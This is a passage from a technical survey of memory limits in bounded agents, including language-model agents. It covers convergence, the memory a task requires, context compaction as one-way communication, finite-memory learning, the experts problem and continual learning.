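Rubinstein also left out the effort of working out which strategy to use, which may matter more than memory for language-model agents. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested three ways of making decisions in five repeated games, all with Qwen 3.5-27B. Agents that predicted only the other player's next move generally failed to sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards, while agents that inferred the other player's strategy and planned ahead succeeded. Since all the agents used the same model, the difference probably came from how they reasoned rather than how much they could store.

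### When a bounded agent has converged

Researchers in reinforcement learning often want to prove that a learning agent converges. This usually means that the agent's behavior in each state of the environment stops changing. But the agent often cannot observe the environment's state, and its designers may not know what the states are. Finite memory makes it possible to define convergence in terms of the agent instead, and Abel and colleagues propose two such definitions.

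Under one definition, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states needed to reproduce everything it might do from then on can no longer fall. Suppose an agent tries out actions on a fixed schedule for 1,000 steps and then alternates between two actions forever. Reproducing its behaviour may take about 1,000 states at the start, but it takes only two after step 1,000. The agent has then converged, although its actions keep changing.

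For a bounded agent this must happen eventually, because the number starts out finite, never rises and cannot drop below one. Turing's machine that prints longer and longer runs of ones never converges in this sense, since no finite number of states can reproduce the rest of its output. An agent that has settled on a bad habit has also converged, because the definition does not depend on how well the agent behaves.

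Abel and colleagues define convergence in performance by comparing how well an agent performs each time it returns to the same state. They measure the largest gap in performance between such visits and follow how that gap shrinks over time. Performance has converged only when every change in it comes with a change in the agent's state. For example, a shop agent with only one state orders ten umbrellas a week whatever happens. If the climate gets drier, its earnings fall even though the agent has not changed. Its behaviour converges at once, but its performance does not converge until the weather settles.

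### Loops inside robust agents

Finiteness also makes it possible to infer something about how an agent works from what it achieves. Success in a single finite environment does not support such an inference, because a large enough lookup table can get arbitrarily close to the best possible performance by listing the right action for enough situations.

The difference matters when the environment grows. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor and has to touch the left wall and then the right wall. It can detect only whether it is touching a wall. A table could list the correct move for every history that can arise in corridors of up to 100 metres. In a much longer corridor, the robot would run out of entries before reaching the left wall. It would then need a default move, and neither "always left" nor "always right" completes the task. A machine with two states, one for going left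 until it touches a wall and another for going right, succeeds in every corridor.

This holds quite generally for deterministic finite-state policies. A table with finitely many entries can do better than its default action in only finitely many combinations of starting point and goal. As the environments grow, its number of successes grows no faster than if it always took the default action. A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every single-action policy therefore cannot be such a table. It must take each of at least two actions in response to infinitely many different inputs. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by revisiting states, so its diagram must contain at least two separate loops. In the robot, these loops are "keep going left" and "keep going right".

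Having two loops is far less than planning or having a model of the world, and many trivial machines have them. But the proof does derive internal structure from performance, which is impossible knowing only how well the agent does in one finite environment.

### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI looks much less like an ideal for real agents once one considers their limits. It is still a useful toy model for studying how a preference for simple explanations combines with planning. An obvious way to make it more realistic is to consider only environments that a program can simulate with limited time or memory. A computer could usually run the resulting agent in principle, but the calculations would still take far too long. For some narrower classes, such as environments with a small number of states, an agent can find nearly optimal behaviour in a reasonable time, but these classes have other serious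 shortcomings.

AIXI considers every computable environment, so the real one is among them if it is computable. A realistic agent can consider only environments in which it can work out good plans, which usually means environments it can simulate. The real world is probably not one of these, especially if it contains other agents of similar complexity. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ever finishes. A theory of bounded agents therefore has to explain how to act well when every hypothesis the agent can consider is false, which AIXI was not designed to do.

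### The physical cost of a full memory

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An agent that has filled its memory and records a new megabyte every second must erase eight million bits a second. The minimum heat released by this erasure is less than a millionth of a joule a year.

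Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid even the minimum heat released by erasing information. It keeps a record of its intermediate steps, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing anything. This requires extra memory during the computation. For an agent that receives new observations forever, the method only postpones the problem, since the agent must eventually either find more memory or erase something.

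Physicists have also debated whether such a life could last forever. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that living things in an ever-expanding universe could think forever on a finite supply of energy, by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for ever longer periods. Because a fixed amount of matter can hold only a finite digital memory, he proposed storing information in something like the angle between two stars, which could hold more digits as the stars moved apart. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in 2000 that any civilisation can recover only a finite amount of information over the history of the universe, and that conscious life therefore cannot be eternal. If memory is finite and nothing new comes in, the counting proof applies to thoughts as well as bits, so a deterministic mind that never stopped would eventually have to repeat its thoughts.

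### Agents that run for days or years

These physical limits don't affect an agent that only has to run for a few days. The proof that its configurations must eventually repeat has no practical effect either. An agent with one megabyte of memory might take 2^8,000,000 steps to repeat a configuration, and its hardware will have failed long before that. Defenders of the unbounded model are right to ignore limits of this kind.

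The limit on telling pasts apart comes much sooner, because it depends on n and not on 2^n. Once the same agent has received more than eight million bits of unpredictable data, it has fewer states than there are possible pasts. At a megabyte a second, that takes about one second. A language-model agent with a context window of two megabytes takes longer to reach this point, since text usually arrives more slowly, but it can do so within a working day.

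Repetition can matter in practice too, if little memory survives a restart. Suppose an agent restarts after every failure and carries over only a short note that the tests failed and that it should reinstall a package. If the computer also returns to its earlier condition, a deterministic agent will reinstall the package, fail and write the same note again, even if it has gigabytes of unused disk space. An agent that chooses its actions partly at random might escape this loop, but not necessarily soon.

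An agent's total number of states is still a poor guide to whether it will succeed, since a megabyte of memory is more than enough to count steps but far too little to reproduce a day of video.

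## The view that the memory a task needs is what counts

Some researchers first ask how much information about the past an agent still needs to finish its task correctly, in bits, and then compare that number with the memory it has. On this view, whether memory is finite or can grow without limit matters little on its own. A finite memory may be thousands of times larger than the task requires, and an agent with unlimited storage can still fail if it hasn't kept the information the task needs.

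### Counting the pasts that matter

The classes of pasts that determine whether finitely many states are enough also determine how many bits of memory the task needs. Pasts in the same class require the same responses whatever happens next, so the agent only has to record which class its past belongs to. If there are N classes, this takes log₂ N bits. With fewer than N states, the agent would be in the same state after two pasts that require different responses in some future.

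John Myhill and Anil Nerode used such classes in the 1950s to study finite-state machines. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest machine for a task has exactly one state per class. The agent that watches for two ones in a row has three classes, so it needs about 1.6 bits of memory, or two binary digits in practice.

The theorem covers futures of any length, but an agent often has only a little work left, which can greatly reduce the memory it needs. One example is the agent that reports after each signal whether it has received as many red signals as green ones. After a million signals, the difference between the two counts can have 1,000,001 values. If the signals may go on forever, each value is its own class, and the agent needs about 20 bits. If only ten more signals will arrive, every difference larger than ten leads to the same ten answers of "no", so all of those differences form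 one class. The 11 remaining differences bring the total to 12 classes, and the agent needs less than 4 bits.

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, apply this idea to language-model agents. They pick a moment during a task and specify which histories could have led up to it, which inputs may still arrive, and which outputs would be correct. They also list what the agent will receive again anyway, such as the task description. If F(x, u) is the correct output after history x and future inputs u, two histories x and x′ are equivalent when

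F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for every allowed u.

The execution information requirement is log₂ N, where N is the number of classes of equivalent histories. It covers everything the agent keeps about the past, including external storage, so moving a fact from the context window to a file doesn't lower it.

In one example, an agent has been exploring some code to find a timezone bug. It now only has to name the file to edit and say whether the function should return an "aware" time, which includes a timezone, or a "naive" one, which does not. There are six possible histories. Two of them take different routes to the same answer, "dates.py, aware", so they can share a memory state. A third leads to "dates.py, naive" and needs a separate state. The six histories lead to four different pairs of answers, so the agent needs log₂ 4, or 2, bits of memory. It can discard everything else it read without forgetting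 anything the task needs.

An agent can use those 2 bits only if it knows which four answers they stand for. Writing "dates.py, aware" in plain text takes 120 bits, which is still very little. A standing constraint, an instruction that stays in force for the whole run, is usually just as small. If an agent loses the instruction "do not delete anything until I confirm", lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

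### Running maximums and lookup tables

The same inputs can require very different amounts of memory, depending on what the agent must do with them later. Suppose an agent reads a series of four-digit numbers. Each has 10,000 possible values, so storing one takes b = log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

If the agent will only have to report the largest number, it needs b bits, enough to store one number, however many numbers it reads. Two histories are equivalent exactly when they have the same maximum, and the maximum has 10,000 possible values. If the numbers have labels and someone may ask for any of them, the agent needs mb bits for m numbers, because any two different tables of labeled numbers give different correct answers to at least one question.

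For a million numbers, storing the maximum takes 13.3 bits and storing the table takes about 1.7 megabytes, which is most of what a million-token context window can hold.

In another of Mehrotra and colleagues' tasks, the memory requirement changes near the end. At each step, the agent adds a new number to two of its last 16 answers, and the last four digits of the sum become its next answer. It learns which two to use only when the step arrives, so it must remember all 16, which takes about 212.6 bits.

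Just before the final step, the agent needs exactly one bit less memory. Adding 5,000 to all 16 answers changes the sum of any two by 10,000, which leaves the last four digits the same. The agent therefore no longer has to distinguish each history from the one in which every answer is shifted by 5,000. Earlier in the task it does, because a later step may combine an old answer with a newer one. After the last step, the agent needs no memory for the task.

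If a task requires more memory than an agent has, no agent with that capacity can guarantee a correct result in every allowed case. It might still succeed in most cases, since the requirement is defined for the worst case with no errors allowed. An agent with enough memory can also fail if it keeps the wrong information or miscalculates.

The main difficulty is working out how much memory a task needs. The general method goes through every allowed history and every allowed future, which is feasible only for small artificial tasks. Mehrotra and colleagues could not find the exact requirement for one of their six tasks, in which the agent keeps track of the highest values so far. For real agents, they estimate memory demand from logs, because nobody can list every request that a programmer might make next week.

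### Summaries as one-way messages

Allowing a small chance of error can greatly reduce the memory an agent needs. Suppose an agent has read a one-megabyte file and must later say whether another file is identical to it. If it must always be right, it needs eight million bits of memory, because any two different files it might have read require different answers when the later file matches one of them.

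Suppose the agent picks a random set of positions in the file and records only whether the number of ones in those positions is even or odd. If the second file differs from the first, the bit computed from the same positions will differ half the time. With 20 such bits, the agent will mistake a different file for the original less than once in a million times. The agent must also keep track of which positions it picked, but in practice it can regenerate them from a short random seed.

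Communication complexity is the study of such savings. In the one-way version, Alice knows some data and Bob will receive a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from the message alone. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's probability of error below a chosen limit.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that context compaction is the same problem. The smallest summary from which an agent can answer a set of possible questions, with a given probability of error, is exactly as long as Alice's shortest message. The proof mostly just renames things. Alice is the procedure that writes the summary, Bob is the model that later reads it, and any pair of procedures for one problem works for the other with the same errors. The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out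 the shortest message for many kinds of questions.

For example, suppose an agent records which outside software packages a program uses. Later, someone supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them. The answer is yes or no, but the list could consist of any single package, so an agent that must never be wrong has to remember exactly which packages the program uses. If the program uses 1,000 packages and each has a 32-bit identifier, any summary that preserves this information needs at least 22,000 bits, compared with 32,000 for a plain list of the identifiers.

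The theorem covers a single compaction and a question that does not depend on what the summary contains. Performance can be worse if someone reads the summary first and then asks about whatever is missing. Repeated compaction can't help, since each new summary is made from the previous one. The theorem also guarantees only that a good summary of a certain length exists, not that a language model can write or use it.

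The theorem also helps compare two ways of compacting. Some programs keep parts of the history and delete the rest, as the LangChain toolkit does when it drops old messages. Others rewrite the history, as Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do by having a model summarize it.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that selecting sometimes takes far more space than rewriting. Suppose 1,024 different items could appear in a history, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent must later say exactly which ones did. A rewritten version can use one bit per possible item to mark whether it appeared, for a total of 1,024 bits. Selecting can require 10,240 bits, enough to store every name. Each possible set of items must produce a different selection, and there are exactly as many selections as sets, so every selection must occur for some set. That includes the selection of all 1,024 names, which only a history containing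 all of them can produce.

With n possible items, the ratio is log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million items. This is the advantage of the best possible rewriting, and a summary written by a language model may not come close to it.

### A compaction service and a Bloom filter

Tirmazi and colleagues tested this on set membership, in which the agent must say whether an item was on a list. A well-known compact method for this task is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. For each item on the list, several fixed formulas each pick a position in the row, and the filter sets the bits there to one. To check an item later, one looks at the positions the formulas pick for it. If any holds a zero, the item was certainly not on the list. If all hold ones, it probably was, but other items may have set those bits by chance.

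A method that never misses a listed item and wrongly accepts an unlisted one with probability ε needs at least N log₂(1/ε) bits for N items in the worst case. A Bloom filter needs about 1.44 times as many. For 15,000 items and an error rate of 1%, the minimum is about 12.5 kilobytes, and a Bloom filter takes about 18.

The test used a list of 15,000 web addresses, which took up about 910 kilobytes as plain text, or 500,000 tokens. Tirmazi and colleagues compacted the list with Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8. They told the model that it would later have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list, and that it could use any representation. In each of three runs, they then asked whether each of 200 addresses had been on the list, and half of them had.

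The model was wrong on 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions, no better than random guessing. In the first run it answered "no" to almost every question. When the full list was still in its context, it was wrong only 2% of the time, so compaction caused the errors.

The summaries were about 1.8 kilobytes long, a tenth the size of the 18-kilobyte filter. A Bloom filter as small as the summaries, with less than one bit per address, would have been wrong only about a third of the time. The model could also have written longer summaries, since the context window had room for the entire list. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake bank pages, family-history sites and pages about Canadian hockey. That might help a reader understand what the list was about, but it is almost no help in determining whether a particular address was on it.

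To build the 18-kilobyte filter, the model would have had to calculate about 105,000 positions correctly, which is hard for a model that can only write text. An ordinary program can do this easily, and Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving agents a tool to build the filter. They also caution that they tested only one service, one model and one kind of question. Long lists of unrelated strings are unusually hard to summarise in words, so the result does not show that summaries of ordinary work lose this much.

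### Measuring the decisions that memory preserves

Many tasks have more than one acceptable response, and some mistakes matter more than others. Rate-distortion theory is the study of how short a description can be when some error is acceptable. For a photograph, the error might be the difference in colour between the original and the copy. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, a paper from May 2026, applies the theory to agents and measures how much worse their decisions become when they rely on memory.

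Let μ(h, a) be the average reward for taking action a after history h, and μ*(h) the average reward for the best action. The loss from choosing a is

Δ(h, a) = μ*(h) − μ(h, a).

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves that a group of histories can share a memory state, with a loss of at most ε, exactly when a single action has Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history in the group. Whether the histories resemble each other doesn't matter.

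Suppose an agent has to book one of three restaurants, and its history shows which one the client dislikes. Any two of the three possible histories can share a memory state, because one restaurant suits both, but all three can't share one, because no restaurant suits them all. The agent therefore needs two states, or one bit, to handle three histories. The example also shows that a group of histories may be unable to share a state even when every pair in it can. Finding the best grouping is NP-complete in general, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

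The paper's "exact forgetting boundary" is not a rule for what an agent may safely delete, because the procedure that chooses the memory state sees the question and the full history together. If the question has only two possible answers, the procedure can always work out the answer and store it in one bit. In the test with web addresses, a method that knew the question in advance would need one bit instead of many kilobytes. To delete something permanently, an agent would need a stronger guarantee that for every question it may later face, one action suits all the histories in the group.

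The paper's algorithm, DeMem, separates histories once there is enough evidence that they require different actions. The paper claims "near-minimax regret guarantees", where regret is the gap between DeMem's total reward and that of an agent that always takes the best action given the full history. The upper limit on regret is the sum of three terms, only one of which matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. Another grows with the number of different situations the agent meets, because DeMem has to try every action several times in each. If every situation is new, this term alone exceeds the largest regret possible. A long-running agent never has the same history twice, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on its regret unless the agent first groups its histories in some other way.

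On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, DeMem had the best average score with both of the models in the main comparison. With GPT-4.1-mini it scored 0.920, compared with 0.906 for the next-best system, Mnemis, and 0.763 for giving the model the whole conversation. The lead over Mnemis is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.04 for each system, and Mnemis did slightly better on questions that depend on a single fact. DeMem used a simpler test for conflicts in these experiments because the benchmark does not let it try each action repeatedly. The scores support choosing memories by their effect on answers, but they do not test the theorem.

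A memory's value also depends on what else the agent remembers and on who reads it. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the memory-system developer MemTensor, give an example with three linked projects. The first may or may not be finished, the second may or may not have a valid audit, and the third can go ahead only if the first is finished and the second has a valid audit. Each of these two conditions holds with probability one half. A mistake about either of the first two projects carries a loss of 1/4, and a mistake about the third carries a loss of 1/2.

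An agent that remembers nothing loses 3/8 on average. Remembering whether the first project is finished reduces the loss to 1/4, a gain of 1/8. Remembering the audit as well reduces it to zero, a further gain of 1/4. The second bit is worth twice as much as the first because it settles two decisions. If the agent is badly designed and uses a default plan whenever either bit is missing, the first bit is worth nothing on its own. The number of bits a task needs is therefore the minimum an agent must keep, but it doesn't show how much the agent gains from keeping only some of them.

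### Recomputing instead of remembering

An agent can do some calculations with much less memory than they seem to need. The most general example is Williams's theorem, which shows that any computation a multitape Turing machine can do in t steps can be done with about √(t log t) squares of memory. Most researchers had long believed a saving this large was impossible.

The proof cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. In b steps the machine can move at most b squares along each tape, so each block involves only a few short stretches of tape. The result of a block depends only on the results of the block just before it and the few blocks in which the machine last visited the same stretches. Each of these also depends on a few earlier blocks. Tracing these dependencies back gives a tree with about t/b levels, which ends in blank tape and pieces of the original input.

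Working through the tree in the obvious way requires storing one result of about b bits for each level, which adds up to t bits and saves nothing. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same memory for many levels at once, by adding each new value to whatever the memory already holds and subtracting it later. This reduces the total to roughly b + (t/b) log b bits, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

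*You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that one can reuse memory but not time, and that the new memory-saving method takes longer than the original computation. Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan (2026), in *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, put the method's running time at 2 to a power proportional to √(t log t), where t is the original number of steps. For a computation of 1,000 steps, ignoring the constant, that is about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could finish.

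The theorem also does not cover every kind of computer. Ordinary computers can jump to any location in memory, and Williams could extend the result to them only when the pattern of jumps is easy to compute in advance. Henzinger and colleagues describe a manuscript from OpenAI that gives a weaker saving for such machines in general, reducing memory from t to roughly t^(4/5). For machines that make random choices, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) gives a bound of t/√(log t), which divides the memory for a trillion steps by only about six.

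None of this helps with inputs that an agent can no longer read, because the leaves of the tree are pieces of the original input. Suppose an agent receives a million random bits and then has to report one of them, without knowing in advance which. If it can still read the bits, it only needs a 20-bit counter to find the right one. If it can't, it needs a million bits of memory, because each possible sequence forms a separate class. The √(t log t) formula gives about 4,500 bits for a million steps, but an agent with that much memory can't store the sequence or recover it by recomputing.

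An agent can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. For example, it can discard the averages it calculated from a set of measurements and recalculate them when needed, but it has to keep the measurements, which take up space. If the calculation involved random choices, the agent also has to keep a record of those, or it may get a different result the second time.

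## Does bounded memory force an agent to forget?

People who insist on finitely many states often conclude that real agents must forget. Defenders of the unbounded model reply that the owner can add memory. The claim that a bounded agent must forget can mean three different things. It can mean that the agent must discard some information about its past, or that it must lose information on which a later correct action depends, which is forgetting in the strict sense. The strongest claim is that the agent must keep doing worse than one with unbounded memory for as long as it runs.

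A long-running agent with bounded memory can almost never avoid discarding information about its past, because it eventually has more possible pasts than memory states. But this loss may do no harm, and whether stronger claims about forgetting are true depends on the task.

### A task that never outgrows its memory

Suppose a machine controls the barrier of a car park with 500 spaces and has to let a car in exactly when there is room. It needs to store only the number of cars inside, which ranges from 0 to 500 and fits in 9 bits. If 2,000 cars arrive every day, the machine handles about 7.3 million arrivals in ten years. It discards every number plate and arrival time, yet makes the same decisions as a machine that kept them all.

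The number of cars is a sufficient state, meaning it keeps every difference between pasts that matters to a later decision. An agent with room for such a state isn't forced to forget anything, and more memory wouldn't improve its decisions.

A small change to the task can determine whether a fixed memory is enough. If a car park with 500 spaces charges drivers by the hour, its machine has to store an arrival time for each car inside, which is never more than 500 times at once. If the machine has to recognise every car that has ever visited, each new car adds something to remember, and no fixed memory is enough forever.

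### Two coins and a few states

An agent can also keep making mistakes in a very simple world that never changes. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) studied an agent that has to work out which of two probability distributions its observations come from. For example, it might know that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, with both equally likely at the start. After every toss, it guesses which probability is correct.

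The agent's memory can take m values. Its next state depends only on its current state, the latest toss and perhaps a random choice, and the rule for updating it never changes. Hellman and Cover measured the agent's probability of error in the long run. An agent with unbounded memory can count heads and tails, and its probability of error goes to zero. For an agent with m states, they proved that the lowest error it can approach is

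P* = [2(π₀π₁γ^(m−1))^½ − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1).

π₀ and π₁ are the starting probabilities of the two hypotheses, and γ measures how strongly single observations can favour one over the other. Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is two thirds as likely, so γ is 1.5 divided by 2/3, or 2.25. The formula applies only when γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the starting odds in favour of the likelier hypothesis. With equal odds this is always true, and the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)).

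| Memory states | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.025 |
| 32 (5 bits) | about 1 in 290,000 |
| 256 (1 byte) | about 1 in 10^45 |

An agent can get close to these limits by arranging its states in a row. It moves one place right after heads and one place left after tails, and guesses according to which half of the row it is in. When it reaches either end, it leaves only occasionally, at random. The less often it leaves, the closer its error comes to the limit.

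The error can't reach zero because a misleading series of tosses can always carry the agent from the correct end of the row to the wrong one. With a fixed number of states, this doesn't become less likely over time. If an agent counts without limit, its count moves further from zero over time, so it takes a longer and longer misleading series to change its answer. A bounded agent could instead settle permanently on an answer, but it would have to do so after limited evidence and might settle on the wrong one.

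This is the clearest support for the claim that bounded agents do worse forever, because nobody is trying to mislead the agent and neither its task nor the coin changes. But the table also shows that the disadvantage can matter very little. With one byte of memory, the agent would almost certainly never make an observable mistake late in the run. Even if the coins had probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, it could reduce its error to 0.025 with about 900 states, which fit in 10 bits. Yakowitz (1974), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing by Finite Memory Algorithms*, showed that finite-state machines can tell apart any finite set of probabilities as accurately as one likes, provided the designer chooses the accuracy before the number of states.

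The limit also depends on the update rule staying the same. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz describe Cover's earlier result that four states are enough for the error to approach zero if the rule may change with time. The agent then needs to know the time, and a clock that never restarts needs unlimited memory, though in practice a 64-bit clock would be enough.

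### What a random choice can save

The agent in the last example leaves the ends of its row at random. Abel and colleagues' definition of a bounded agent doesn't allow this, because it requires a deterministic update. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any number of states m, there are problems on which every deterministic agent with m states does little better than chance, while an agent with two states and random updates is almost always right.

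Suppose a warning light on a pump flashes on average once every 1,000 seconds if the pump is failing, and once every million seconds if it is sound. An agent with two states, "failing" and "sound", moves to "failing" whenever the light flashes. If it returns to "sound" after the first second without a flash, it will nearly always be in "sound". If it never returns, it will eventually be in "failing" for every pump. But if it returns with a probability of about 1 in 32,000 each second, it will be correct about 97% of the time, whether the pump is failing or sound.

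A deterministic agent could instead use a timer, returning to "sound" after 5,000 seconds without a flash. It would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but the timer takes 13 bits. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits is enough to make up for the lack of randomness. Requiring deterministic updates therefore matters most when memory is very small.

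Old evidence also becomes less useful if the world changes. In *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, Monte and Said (2010) studied an agent whose observations depend on a hidden condition that can change. They found that the best memory rule for such an agent, among rules that treat the two possible answers alike, may be deterministic.

### Following the best expert

Many agents choose among more than two options. In a standard problem, n experts each give advice every day for T days. Each day the agent follows one expert and then learns the loss, between 0 and 1, for every expert's advice. Its regret is its total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single expert.

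In the usual method, multiplicative weights, the agent gives every expert a weight, reduces it each day in proportion to the loss from that expert's advice, and picks experts at random in proportion to their weights. With n experts, the agent's total regret over T days is at most about √(T log n), so its average regret per day shrinks towards zero as T grows. However, the agent has to store a weight for every expert.

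Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022) proved in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* that an average regret of r per day requires at least on the order of n/(r²T) bits of memory. Equivalently, an agent with S bits of memory has a total regret of at least about √(nT/S). This holds even without an adversary, when every day's advice and outcomes come from the same unchanging distribution.

With a million experts, a memory of size 10,000 and a million days, this comes to an average regret of about 0.01 per day, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent with room for every weight would have about 0.001. After 100 million days, these averages fall to about 0.001 and 0.0001. The smaller memory makes regret ten times as large, but average regret still shrinks towards zero. The gap in total regret between the two agents keeps growing, so whether the agent with less memory does worse forever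 depends on whether regret is totalled or averaged.

The lower bound applies when even the best expert makes many mistakes. If some expert is almost always right, an agent needs very little memory, because it can follow each expert in turn until that expert has made too many mistakes.

Srinivas and colleagues could match their lower bound only when the days come in random order. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) gives the first method that works for any sequence of losses, as long as the losses don't depend on what the agent does. The agent runs multiplicative weights on a small pool of experts. It regularly adds a few new experts at random, and the difficult part is deciding which ones to drop.

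Peng and Zhang's agent drops an expert only if another expert that has been in the pool longer has done about as well since the newer one joined. Dropping the experts with the highest average loss wouldn't work, because the best expert overall might do slightly worse than some newcomers during a third of the periods, be dropped in one of them, and take a long time to be picked again.

Identifying even an approximately best expert requires memory proportional to n, but doing nearly as well as the best one requires much less. The agent can forget almost everything it knew about most experts and still make good decisions. With memory of about √n, Peng and Zhang's method has total regret that grows as T^(4/5). *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (2023) reduces this to about T^(2/3). Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, then achieved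 regret of √(nT/S), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) still describes their result as the culmination of this work.

The agent needs more memory if an adversary can see which experts it has followed and set future losses accordingly. Peng and Rubinstein proved that, with n experts, memory of about √n is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the agent's average regret vanishes. For a million experts, that is about 1,000. The adversary can assign high losses to the agent's recent choices, and an agent that remembers few experts has few good alternatives. If the adversary can also see the agent's probabilities for today's choice, the agent needs memory proportional to n.

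Adversaries of this kind are a reasonable model of competitors who watch what an agent does and respond. Peng and Rubinstein's method for losses fixed in advance needs memory that grows slowly with the length of the run, roughly as a power of the length's logarithm, so it does not show what a machine with fixed memory can achieve on an endless run.

All these results compare the agent with the best expert, however much that expert has to remember. *Learning what to remember* (2022) instead compares it with N experts who can each remember only M facts. An adversary divides the experts into two groups that remember different facts, sees which facts the agent has kept, and asks about the ones it hasn't. The agent makes about M/2 mistakes, while half the experts make none. The adversary then does the same with that half.

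With 1,024 experts and 100 facts, this goes on for ten rounds, and the agent makes about 500 mistakes. The agent forgets here because it has to choose what to keep before it hears the questions. But the adversary then runs out of experts, so the argument shows only a fixed number of extra mistakes, not a loss that continues indefinitely.

### Learning one task after another

A learning agent may also have to stay good at old tasks while it learns new ones. Neural networks often fail at this because training on a new task changes the parameters that the old tasks depended on, and performance on the old tasks collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they call the attempt to avoid it continual learning.

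Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, studied what an algorithm would need to avoid forgetting altogether. They allow any test of whether the agent's parameters are good enough for a task. An algorithm is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks, its parameters after each new task still pass the test for every task so far. Each task rules out some parameter settings, and the agent has to find one that no task so far has ruled out.

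For example, suppose an agent sets the temperature of a shared office, and each person who joins accepts a certain range. The first accepts 18 to 22 degrees and the second 20 to 24, so the agent chooses 21. A third accepts only 19 to 20. Only 20 suits all three, but an agent that remembered only "21" can't work out whether 19 or 20 would suit the first two people. It should have remembered the range that suited both, 20 to 22.

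Knoblauch and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an optimal algorithm must have what they call perfect memory. Such an algorithm must store at least one element from each set of equivalent elements, but it doesn't need a complete record of the past. In the office example, the lowest and highest acceptable temperatures are enough, however many people join. If people could accept arbitrary sets of temperatures, the agent could keep one bit for each possible setting. A neural network has far too many possible settings for that. The problem is also NP-hard in general, so even an agent with enough memory may have no fast way to find parameters that suit every task.

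In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) calculated how the memory a learner needs grows with the number of tasks. The learner is given a sequence of labeling tasks. It can draw any number of examples from the current task but can't go back to an earlier one. At the end, its error must be at most ε on every task. A single rule labels every example in every task correctly, so the tasks never contradict each other.

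For some families of tasks, a learner that sees k + 1 tasks once each needs on the order of

kdb/ε

bits of memory. Here b is the number of bits in one example, and d measures how varied the possible rules are. The memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks, as it would if the agent trained a separate learner for each one. Learning them together saves essentially nothing in the worst case.

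A simplified version of the proof involves three people. Alice has a secret number labeled "yes". Bob has a list of half the other numbers, all labeled "no". Charlie receives either Alice's number or one from Bob's list and has to say whose it is. If Alice tells Bob nothing useful about her number, Bob has to describe his long list to Charlie in detail. In the next version, Alice has a separate secret number for each part of each earlier task, and Bob's list concerns only one of those tasks. Alice doesn't know which one, so she has to send information about all of them. Her message to Bob represents the learner's memory before the final task.

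An agent needs much less memory if it can see the tasks again. With c passes over the whole sequence, Chen and colleagues' method needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, ignoring some factors that grow more slowly. For 100 tasks and a permitted error of 1%, the lower bound for a single pass is about 10,000 times db bits, while the method needs about 100 times db with four passes and 10 times db with eight. Chen and colleagues admit that several passes may seem of little use to an agent that learns throughout its life, since "you only live once", but they point out that a robot or a self-driving car often returns to similar places.

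This makes a repetitive world much easier to handle than one that is always new. An agent can also store old examples and retrain on them, but they take up memory.

If each new task adds a kilobyte that the agent must keep, a gigabyte is enough for a million tasks, or almost two years at one new task a minute. At that rate, a language model's two-megabyte context window would last about 33 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that worst-case results don't always predict how hard a problem is in practice, especially in machine learning. Real tasks often have much in common, but the paper's proof relies on tasks for which that doesn't help.

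### A fixed world that seems to change

Both of these papers on continual learning require the agent to remain good at every task it has ever seen. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, think the goal should instead be to earn the highest average reward over an endless run, given a limit on the agent's computation. If a task never returns, losing what the agent knew about it doesn't lower that average, so this report calls the loss discarding rather than forgetting.

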